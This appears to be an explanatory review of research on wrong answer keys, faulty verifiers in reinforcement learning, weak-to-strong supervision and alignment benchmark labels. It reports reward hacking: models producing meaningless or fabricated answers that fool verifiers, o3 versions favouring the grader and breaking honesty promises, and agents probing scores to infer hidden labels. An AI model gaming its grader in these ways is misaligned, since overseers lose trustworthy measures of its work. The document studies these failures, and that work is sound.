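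Human review takes less time if people check only the answers on which graders disagree. FactForm disagreed with at least one of three ordinary judges on 167 of the 998 new answers. Two annotators labelled these and 233 others in about 18 hours in total. At that pace, the 167 disputed answers would take the pair about seven and a half hours, and all 998 would take about 45. The disputed answers probably take longer than the others, because the annotators agreed much less on them, with a kappa of 0.50 compared with 0.85. As with exam keys, reviewers still need to check a random sample of undisputed answers to catch mistakes that the graders share.

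Developers can also leave the verdicts as they are and correct the overall score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this by building the judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest version, suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones, roughly the rates of the yes-or-no judge above. If it accepts 60% of a model's answers, the share *a* that is really correct satisfies

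0.80*a* + 0.03(1 − *a*) = 0.60

which gives *a* = 74%. The error rates must come from a sample with reliable human grades, and they must apply to the model under test. This isn't guaranteed, because Thakur and colleagues found that one small judge scored some models too high and others too low. The correction also can't identify which verdicts were wrong, so it doesn't help when each verdict serves as a reward in training.

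## Reinforcement learning on answers that may be wrong

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem several times, a verifier compares each final answer with a reference, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. The verifier may be a short program that compares two numbers, a set of software tests or an LLM judge. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, DeepSeek popularised the method with its model R1.

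### From verdicts to a training signal

Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. An accepted answer earns a reward *r* of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage:

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

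Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right four times, but the key is wrong and two of the incorrect answers match it. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each matching answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, and each of the others gets −0.25/0.433:

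| Answers | Number | Advantage with the right key | Advantage with the wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Incorrect, matching the wrong key | 2 | −1.00 | +1.73 |
| Incorrect in other ways | 2 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

The wrong key makes one particular mistake more likely and the correct answer less likely. If only one answer had matched the key, its advantage would have been even larger, at +2.65.

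If no answer matches the wrong key, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. All the advantages are then 0, so the question has no effect on the model. The computation is wasted, and the model misses what it could have learned from the right key.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure the damage as the distance between the two sets of advantages. They square the difference for each answer, add up the squares and take the square root. In the example, the distance is 5.0, close to the maximum of 5.7 for eight answers. It would be 2.8 if no answer matched the wrong key.

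The researchers studied training without an answer key, in which the model's most common answer to each question serves as the reference. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply as more of these majority answers were wrong. Leaving out the questions with wrong majority answers kept training stable. When the researchers could correct only a limited number of references, correcting those with the largest distances helped most. Calculating the distance requires the right answer, so they trained a small classifier to predict the distance.

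### Wrong keys that a model can match

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label "active" if the model sometimes gives that answer, and "inactive" if it never does. To compare the two, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive labels, they replaced the right answers with text that the model was very unlikely to produce. For active labels, they used incorrect answers that the model had just given. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests and three tests of other subjects:

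| Share of wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Before training, the model scored 24.8 in mathematics and 27.7 in other subjects. It still improved a great deal when trained with 90% inactive labels, but ended up worse than it started with 90% active labels. At 50%, the two kinds of label did almost equal harm in mathematics, so the distinction between them doesn't explain every result.

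A model can also learn a key's wrong answer when it rarely gives that answer before training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a model on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. The correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.70, but the key gives 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%. At that rate, about six in ten groups of eight attempts would contain no match with the key. But the model made 1,024 attempts in every training step, and each match had a large advantage. In fewer than 100 steps, the model matched the key almost every time.

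Training on this problem still improved the model's results on other mathematics tests. Most of the steps leading to 12.8 are correct, so the rewards probably reinforced good reasoning as well as the rounding error.

### How verifier errors weaken the signal

A verifier can also make mistakes when the key is right. Suppose it accepts a share *α* of incorrect answers and rejects a share *β* of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 1 − *β* on average, and an incorrect one earns *α*. If a share *p* of the answers is correct, the mean reward is

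*p*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *p*)*α*

Subtracting this mean from each average reward gives

- (1 − *p*)(1 − *α* − *β*) for correct answers
- −*p*(1 − *α* − *β*) for incorrect answers

With a perfect verifier, these would be 1 − *p* and −*p*. The errors therefore multiply the signal by

*J* = 1 − *α* − *β*

If *J* is positive, the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. If *J* is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness. If *J* is negative, the rewards favour incorrect answers. This result is exact only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

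Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Verifier | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

By this measure, the language model's signal is a little over half as strong as the program's.

When a question's key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so *β* is 1 and *J* equals −*α*, which is never positive. In the example with eight answers, the verifier accepts two of the four incorrect ones, so *J* is −0.5. A set of questions can have a high average *J* even if the verifier rewards a mistake over the correct answer on some of them.

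Some experiments agree well with the formula. In one that the survey describes, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so *J* was 0.2. Training still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. When they reversed half the rewards, making *J* zero, the model learned nothing.

But the formula fails in several other cases:

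- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although *J* was 0.4.
- In an experiment on writing code with *J* at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Without errors it scored 20.8.
- In another set of experiments, random errors cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Training there ran for a fixed time, with a penalty for moving far from the original model, so slower learning could also lower the final score.
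- Purely random rewards, for which *J* is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. Llama and OLMo models gained little from them or got worse, so the gains probably depended partly on what the Qwen model had learned earlier. Its training data may have included the test, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers attribute the gains to a detail of the training algorithm, and others report gains in models outside the Qwen family.

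### The dispute over wrong answer keys

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that even a completely wrong answer key did little harm. They used answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a verifier had marked incorrect as the key. Training on these answers improved models by up to 24 points on MATH-500, and the result was within 5% of that from training on correct answers.

Zhu and Kang, who also trained models on BIRD's faulty queries, checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers by hand and found that 8 were correct. Some had been rejected because the original key listed only one of several valid answers, and others because the verifier failed to recognise the right answer in a different format.

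To clean the set, Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each problem. A program and a second language model then removed any supposedly wrong answer that matched one of these, which cut the set by 16.4% and left 12,769 problems. Finding 8 correct answers among 20 would be unlikely if only 16.4% were correct, so the filter may have missed some correct answers. However, Zhu and Kang checked 100 of the second model's verdicts by hand and found no errors.

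After this cleaning, the wrong answers did more harm. Trained on them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than it did after training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of American competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting the final answer in the required format.

Zhu and Kang call the earlier findings invalid, but one part of them still holds. Training on wrong answers did make the model more accurate on a single attempt. The format reward raised accuracy at least as much, so the gain doesn't show that the model learned mathematics from the wrong answers. When models could make several attempts at each problem, the one trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than the untrained one.

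The wrong answers were mistakes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already made, so many of them were active labels. During training, the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on correct ones, because repeating its own mistakes was easier than solving hard problems.

Random numbers were even worse as keys and left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. This is surprising, since most random numbers should be inactive. Chance matches may have supplied most of the training signal, because Zhu and Kang used groups of 16 answers, in which a single match gets an advantage of 3.87.

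When only 10% of the answers were wrong, the average loss was still 1.5 points. Zhu and Kang also tried five modified versions of GRPO with half of the answers wrong, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with a correct key. One was designed to correct for noisy rewards, and the researchers gave it the true error rate.

### Why some models tolerate more errors

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that tolerance for wrong answers in training depends on the model and the subject. They replaced some of the right answers with the model's most frequent mistake. Up to 30% wrong answers made little difference in most cases. In mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains even when 70% of the answers were wrong. Llama models did worse in both subjects once half the answers were wrong, and so did a Qwen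 model on puzzles about graphs and grids.

The researchers attribute the difference to what the models had learned before this training. Qwen's developers had trained it on much more mathematics, while puzzles of this kind are rare in training data. In mathematics, Llama's rewards rose at almost the same rate whatever the share of wrong answers, so it apparently memorised answers instead of learning to solve the problems. Its written reasoning also often failed to support its final answer, even when that answer was correct.

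To test this explanation, Rahman and colleagues gave a small Llama model more training on mathematical text and on worked solutions with detailed reasoning. The model then improved during reinforcement learning even when 70% of the answers were wrong. This result supports the explanation, but the extra training changed more than the quality of the model's reasoning, so other changes may also have contributed.

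These results look much milder than those of Yang and colleagues, whose model scored six points lower in mathematics with 10% active labels than with 10% inactive ones. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues kept the labels active by repeatedly choosing new wrong answers from the model's latest attempts. A fixed wrong answer can become inactive if the model stops giving it. Real answer keys are fixed, so their errors may do less harm than those in the Yang experiment.

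Yang and colleagues also used the model's progress to repair the labels. Early in training, accuracy rose at a similar rate on questions with right and wrong labels, because what the model learned from the correctly labeled questions helped it with the others. They replaced a label with the model's most common answer if that answer had stayed the same and was becoming more frequent. More than 90% of the answers selected this way were correct. With half of the labels wrong and active, the repairs raised the mathematics score from 35.5 to 41.9. The method depends on the model finding the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, so it could reinforce an error that the model makes consistently.

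### Errors that a model can learn

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random verifier errors from systematic ones. A random error is unrelated to the content of the answer, as when the verifier reverses one verdict in five by chance. A systematic error depends on some feature of the question or the answer, such as its format. A model can learn to produce or avoid that feature, so the verifier's error rate can change during training.

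To compare the two, the researchers trained two small models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums perfectly, so the researchers could add one kind of error to the verifier and still track the models' true accuracy. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. The added errors had very different effects:

| Error added to the verifier | Effect on training |
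|---|---|
| Reverses some verdicts at random | Slower, with similar final accuracy in most cases |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Much slower |
| Accepts incorrect answers close to the right number | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain word | Accuracy stops rising too early or collapses |

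Systematic false rejections did limited damage because the models could avoid them. When the verifier rejected English, for example, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. But if a verifier rejects every answer to a certain type of question, the model can't avoid the rejections and learns nothing from those questions.

False acceptances were more dangerous because the models learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier would accept. A verifier that accepted numbers close to the right one was accepting nearly every incorrect answer after about 50 steps. At that point *J* was close to zero, and exactly right answers earned nearly the same reward on average as incorrect ones.

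When the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word, the model's final accuracy depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report 85.6% with an error-free verifier, 64.3% with one word and 0.6% with another. The first word usually appeared at the start of an ordinary worked solution, so the model kept doing the arithmetic. The second was associated with programming, and the model began to write code it couldn't run and then made up the result.

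Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by using a perfect verifier to compute the average true advantage of all answers that contain a word. If the word is common and its average is negative, rewarding it teaches the model a bad method and accuracy collapses. If the average is positive, accuracy tends to stop rising but doesn't collapse. Rare words with a negative average tend to disappear before they do harm.

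The error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. In another test, the verifier accepted numbers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. When the researchers made it accept errors in only one direction, the verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the rewards pushed them to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

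Using a perfect verifier in one of every ten training steps mostly prevented accuracy from stalling, but preventing a collapse required using one in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded, alongside correct reasoning. The experiments used one simple task and errors that the researchers designed, so they show that these effects can occur but don't measure how common they are.

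Wrong references can cause either kind of error. Scattered mistakes in a mathematics answer key have little in common, so a model can memorise them but can't learn a rule from them. If annotators repeatedly leave DISTINCT out of their database queries, a model can learn to omit it on new questions too.

### What audits of verifiers found

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based verifiers on answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but the verifiers rejected an average of 14% of correct answers. A verifier may fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours, or an angle of 0.5π with 90 degrees. False rejections were more common for stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. On science questions, one of the verifiers rejected about half of the correct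 answers.

How developers set up a verifier also affects whether it accepts answers equivalent to the reference. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four configurations of common mathematics verifiers. The auditors rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, and the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers.

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce false rejections by having a small language model review every answer that a program had rejected. With this review, the model they were training averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, up from 55.0% with the program alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

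The researchers next trained the small reviewer to judge answers. On a fixed set of answers, it then recognised more of the correct ones and accepted fewer wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, however, it did worse than the original reviewer. After about 450 steps, rewards rose sharply while the model's accuracy, as judged separately by GPT-4o, fell. The model had learned to produce certain answers that had no meaningful content but that the reviewer accepted.

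A fixed set of answers can reveal such a weakness only if it includes answers that exploit it. In training, the model produces huge numbers of new answers, and every false acceptance makes similar answers more likely. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested verifiers on answers designed to fool them. Every verifier that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict was vulnerable to some degree, though larger models were generally harder to fool. Verifiers trained to give only a verdict resisted much better, and when the researchers used one of these in training, its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's judgments throughout.

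### Whether a model sides with its grader

A model can earn high rewards by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader will accept. The two strategies produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the strategies apart, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, changed what models believed about the grader and measured how their behaviour changed (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

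Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In the first copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader preferred a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred a longer one. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used the compact style. If the first used it in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A negative gap would mean that the training had shifted the code towards the users' preference.

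The documents had to give the two parties opposite preferences, because when early trials described only one party's preference, models often assumed that the others shared it. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, since a model might recognise the test and choose whatever the testers seemed to want. The documents described only the parties' preferences and not how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

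Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions' answers favored the grader more strongly on average, though the trend varied between tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little between versions.

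Another test had more at stake than coding style. The model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
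|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken promises about as often before it was trained on the documents, so they didn't teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty led it to mostly keep its promise, even though OpenAI's leadership now preferred it to complete the task. Both sets of documents reduced broken promises in the early version, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

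Training that rewards cheating on tests had a similar effect. An unmodified gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 points on average, and a version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from coding tasks. They don't measure the released model, which had safety training. The researchers matched the length and style of the documents for each party, but they can't rule out an unnoticed difference that made one party more persuasive. In some tests, the models rarely recalled the beliefs the documents were meant to teach. A model may side with the grader because it values approval or because approval serves some other goal, and the method can't distinguish between the two.

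Højmark and colleagues did not test wrong answer keys. But a model that favored its grader's expected answer on exam questions would answer 3 to the SAT question about the rolling circle if it predicted that the key listed 3, even if it could work out that the correct answer was 4. Correcting the training keys would stop rewarding such mistakes, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the tendency, because predicting a correct key earns the same reward as working out the correct answer.

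## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

The people who write answer keys and labels usually know at least as much about the task as the model they train. As AI improves, people may have to train models on questions they often get wrong themselves. Researchers have studied this problem in theory and in experiments where a small language model provides the labels in place of a person.

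### Reporting the truth or predicting the human

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video can look good because someone has tampered with the camera, and to predict such a video correctly, the system must in some sense know about the tampering. Its developers therefore train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?"

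The training labels come from people who watch the videos, and two kinds of reporter could result. A "direct translator" reports what the system itself has worked out about the vault. A "human simulator" predicts what a person who saw the video would answer. Suppose people label the first four of these cases:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
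|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photo of it over the lens | Obvious photo | No | No | No |
| The diamond rolls behind the pedestal | Empty pedestal | No | Yes | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect copy | Diamond | None | No | Yes |

Both reporters, the human simulator and the direct translator, match the first three labels. The fourth label is wrong, and only the human simulator matches it. Training therefore favours the human simulator, which then gives the wrong answer about the perfect copy.

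Removing the fourth label only restores the tie. Christiano and colleagues therefore mostly set human mistakes aside and look for ways to favour the direct translator even when every label is right. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change when the system's internal state changes. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among explanations that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers vary as required but reveal nothing more about the diamond.

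These arguments concern models that could exist. They don't establish which kind of reporter training would usually produce.

### A small model in the human's place

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, began to test this at OpenAI by comparing three models on each task:

- The supervisor is a small model that learns from gold labels on half of the training data and then labels the other half, making mistakes.
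- The student is a larger model that learns from the supervisor's labels.
- The ceiling is the same larger model, trained on gold labels instead.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled ImageNet pictures to train a student built on a newer vision model. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the test pictures and the student on 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet and the ceiling, a PGR of 42%.

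The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pre-train as the smallest. The results varied by task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% for some pairs of similar size |
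| Predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students did better than their supervisors almost everywhere. Burns and colleagues suggest that the students had already learned much of what they needed in pre-training, so even faulty labels could indicate which task to do. Results were weakest on the third task, which is the closest to real practice because developers use such predictions as rewards when they train assistants.

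### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary training pushes the student towards the supervisor's label even when the student has good reason to think it wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore added a "confidence loss", which in effect trains the student towards a mixture of two answers:

target = (1 − *α*) × supervisor's probability of "yes" + *α* × student's own verdict

The student's answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For the largest students, *α* rises from 0 to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20% but the student leans towards "yes", the target is 0.20 at first. Once *α* reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so training pushes the student towards its own answer.

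This method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also strengthens any mistakes the student is confident in. It assumes that the share of "yes" answers is known, because it sets the threshold for the student's verdict so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes".

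### How often students copied mistakes

If a student agrees with its supervisor on more questions than the supervisor gets right, some of that agreement must be on wrong answers. Burns and colleagues often found this much agreement after ordinary training, on all three kinds of task. Students also seemed to copy their supervisors more as training went on. On the language tasks, stopping each student at its most accurate point would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires gold labels.

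Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their weaker supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. On ImageNet's mislabelled pictures, by contrast, larger models matched the wrong labels more often. The amount of training may explain the difference, since Burns and colleagues trained their students only briefly, on relatively little data.

The kind of error in the labels mattered as much as the number of errors. In a simplified test on science questions, the supervisors used only some of the information available to the student, so the student could reproduce their answers exactly, and it improved very little on them. When the researchers replaced these labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. Reinforcement learning showed a similar difference between the effects of random and systematic verifier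 errors.

The most extreme test made copying trivial. The researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect":

| Questions | Average PGR, ordinary training | Average PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 20% | About 80% |
| With the supervisor's verdict added | 0.2% | 4.6% |

The last figure has a margin of error of nearly 11 points, so the true value could be zero. Repeating the verdict was now the easiest way for the students to match the labels, though they had not lost any knowledge.

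Burns and colleagues warn that human supervision may resemble this test more than it resembles their main experiments. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes, because they learn from human text. GPT-4's pre-training gave it no comparable practice at predicting a small model's mistakes, so those may be easier to avoid copying than human ones.

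A second caveat is that the students' pre-training data probably included human answers to similar questions. The ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because the student's vision model was pre-trained on unlabeled pictures. The student's PGR was still 42%.

### Why the test needs gold labels

Burns and colleagues used gold labels to train both the supervisor and the ceiling model, and to calculate all three scores. They also checked their methods against gold labels many times during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. When people supervise a model that knows more than they do, they have no such labels, so they can't calculate the PGR or tell whether a method has worked.

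Errors in the gold labels affect the PGR too. If the ceiling model in the AlexNet experiment learned some of ImageNet's wrong labels, its score rose, and a student that gave the right answers appeared to have recovered less of the gap.

### Repeating the experiment with open models

The research group EleutherAI found that Llama 3 8B consistently outperformed a much smaller supervisor, Qwen1.5 0.5B, across 21 language datasets. Of the training changes the group tried, only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

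Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks with the confidence loss. On average, the supervisors were right on 79.2% of questions, the students on 82.5% and the ceiling models on 86.3%, which gives a PGR of 46%. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, students answered 71.9% correctly. Since the tasks have only two possible answers, they repeated the supervisor's mistake on the other 28.1%.

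Students also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Goel and colleagues conclude that the supervisors passed on some knowledge that the students lacked. Some of these correct answers may be luck, because two training runs of the same model rarely make exactly the same mistakes.

Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes before training differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, and Goel and colleagues fear this trend will reduce such gains. But they compared models with others of roughly equal ability, so the trend may not apply to a weak supervisor and a much stronger student.

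### What theory says about inherited errors

Theorists have linked a student's gain to its "misfit", which is how far its answers after training differ from the supervisor's. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic result as

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − *ε*)

where *ε* is a correction term. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a misfit of zero, so the formula guarantees it no gain. The result often depends on the assumption that the student is able to represent the truth. Without such conditions, a student could also differ from its supervisor by being wrong where the supervisor is right.

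The source of the supervisor's errors also matters. Some errors depend on which examples the supervisor learned from, and would change with a different sample. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) analyzes a mathematical model in which a student can always improve on a supervisor whose errors are mostly of this kind. Correcting errors that persist across samples requires a different mechanism. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) show that in a simple type of network, under the best conditions, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's. Making the supervisor's error ten times smaller then makes the student's a hundred times smaller. Under other conditions, the student doesn't improve on its supervisor.

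*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its framework, a student trained on weak labels doesn't converge on the truth, no matter how many labels it receives.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why it is hard to tell in advance whether training on weak labels will help. Suppose the supervisor's answers contain a pattern that the student cannot represent, so the student leaves it out. If the pattern is a mistake, the student improves on the supervisor, but if it is correct, the student gets worse. Their example has two possible worlds in which the supervisor gives exactly the same answers:

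| | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern is a mistake | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| The pattern is correct | 3.25 | 4.25 |

The two worlds differ only in the truth, so developers can't tell them apart with any amount of unlabelled data. They need some gold labels, though the number doesn't have to grow with the size of the student's internal representation. The proof covers students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels, so it doesn't apply to language models trained in the usual way.

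### Training without the supervisor

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label the examples itself instead of using a weaker model's labels. Their method searches for a set of labels in which each one is easy to predict from the others and no two contradict each other. For instance, two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be labelled correct.

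Models trained on these labels judged mathematics solutions and common misconceptions as well as models trained on gold labels. They were better than models trained on human labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. In a test of identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, the method was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people. Prompting the same model with human labels worked less well, but only 53.8% of those labels were right, barely better than guessing. The human labels may have failed because they contained so little information, rather than because the model copied human mistakes.

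The method did no better than chance when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. It can find only concepts that are already natural to the model. Consistent labels can also be false. A human simulator's answers about the diamond could be as consistent as a direct translator's, so the method might produce either set of answers.

### Where the question stands in 2026

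Researchers have repeatedly shown that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model, but not that it can do so when it predicts the weaker model's mistakes well. In the word-sense test, leading models did give answers that differed from wrong labels, but it is harder for a model to avoid repeating errors in an answer key when its training rewards matching that key.

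AI agents have recently made progress on the measurable version of the problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict which chat replies people prefer, and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Both models were small, with 0.5 billion parameters in the supervisor and 4 billion in the student.

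The agents could not see the gold labels, but they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some worked out labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored highest. The 97% may therefore be too high, although the winning method also worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it.

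The researchers also tried another of the agents' best methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the score by 0.5 points, within the margin of error. They suspect they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's knowledge, since they had asked it only for a one-word choice between two replies, without any reasoning first.

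## Alignment benchmarks: what their labels record

Anthropic's agents reached a PGR of 97%, a score based on how well a student model predicted which of two chat replies people preferred. Developers use many similar labels to test whether a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as they intend. A label may record which reply a person chose, whether a rule matched the text, or whether another model rated the reply acceptable. These are not quite the same as whether the reply is helpful, honest or safe.

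### Aligned means accepted by a judge

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, make this dependence explicit in a mathematical study of how further training weakens a model's safety behaviour. Let *J* be a judge, either a person or a model, that returns 1 for an acceptable reply *y* to a prompt *x* and 0 for any other reply. The aligned set contains every pair that the judge accepts:

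*A*<sub>J</sub> = {(*x*, *y*) : *J*(*x*, *y*) = 1}

A model's alignment score is the probability that *J* accepts its reply to a randomly chosen prompt. Researchers estimate it by sampling *N* replies and calculating the share that *J* accepts.

The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. Sampling error comes from the limited number of replies and shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. If the true score is 80%, the standard error is 1.3 points with 1,000 replies and 6 points with 44, the number of prompts in one of the study's tests. Judge error is the difference between the replies that *J* accepts and those that people would ideally accept, and more replies don't reduce it. Huang and colleagues describe this error as small for the judges they use.

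One of those judges, ShieldGemma-9B, reads a reply and a list of policies. The reply counts as safe if the verdict begins with "No", meaning no violation. A model that answers every prompt with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" would do very well on this test, and a model that writes harmless nonsense might too.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes refusals from irrelevant or incoherent replies. It tested 10 leading international models and 27 local ones on disguised harmful requests from ten countries, such as one for help with a fraud based on South Korea's system of large housing deposits. When an attack failed, a judge also checked which kind of reply the model had given. Among the local models, those with the fewest successful attacks tended to give the most irrelevant replies (a correlation of −0.81). Several of them seem to have looked safe because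 they had not engaged with the request at all.

### What "chosen" and "rejected" mean

Developers often train models on pairs of replies labelled "chosen" and "rejected". A common method, direct preference optimization, makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. For safety training, the chosen reply should be safe and the rejected one unsafe.

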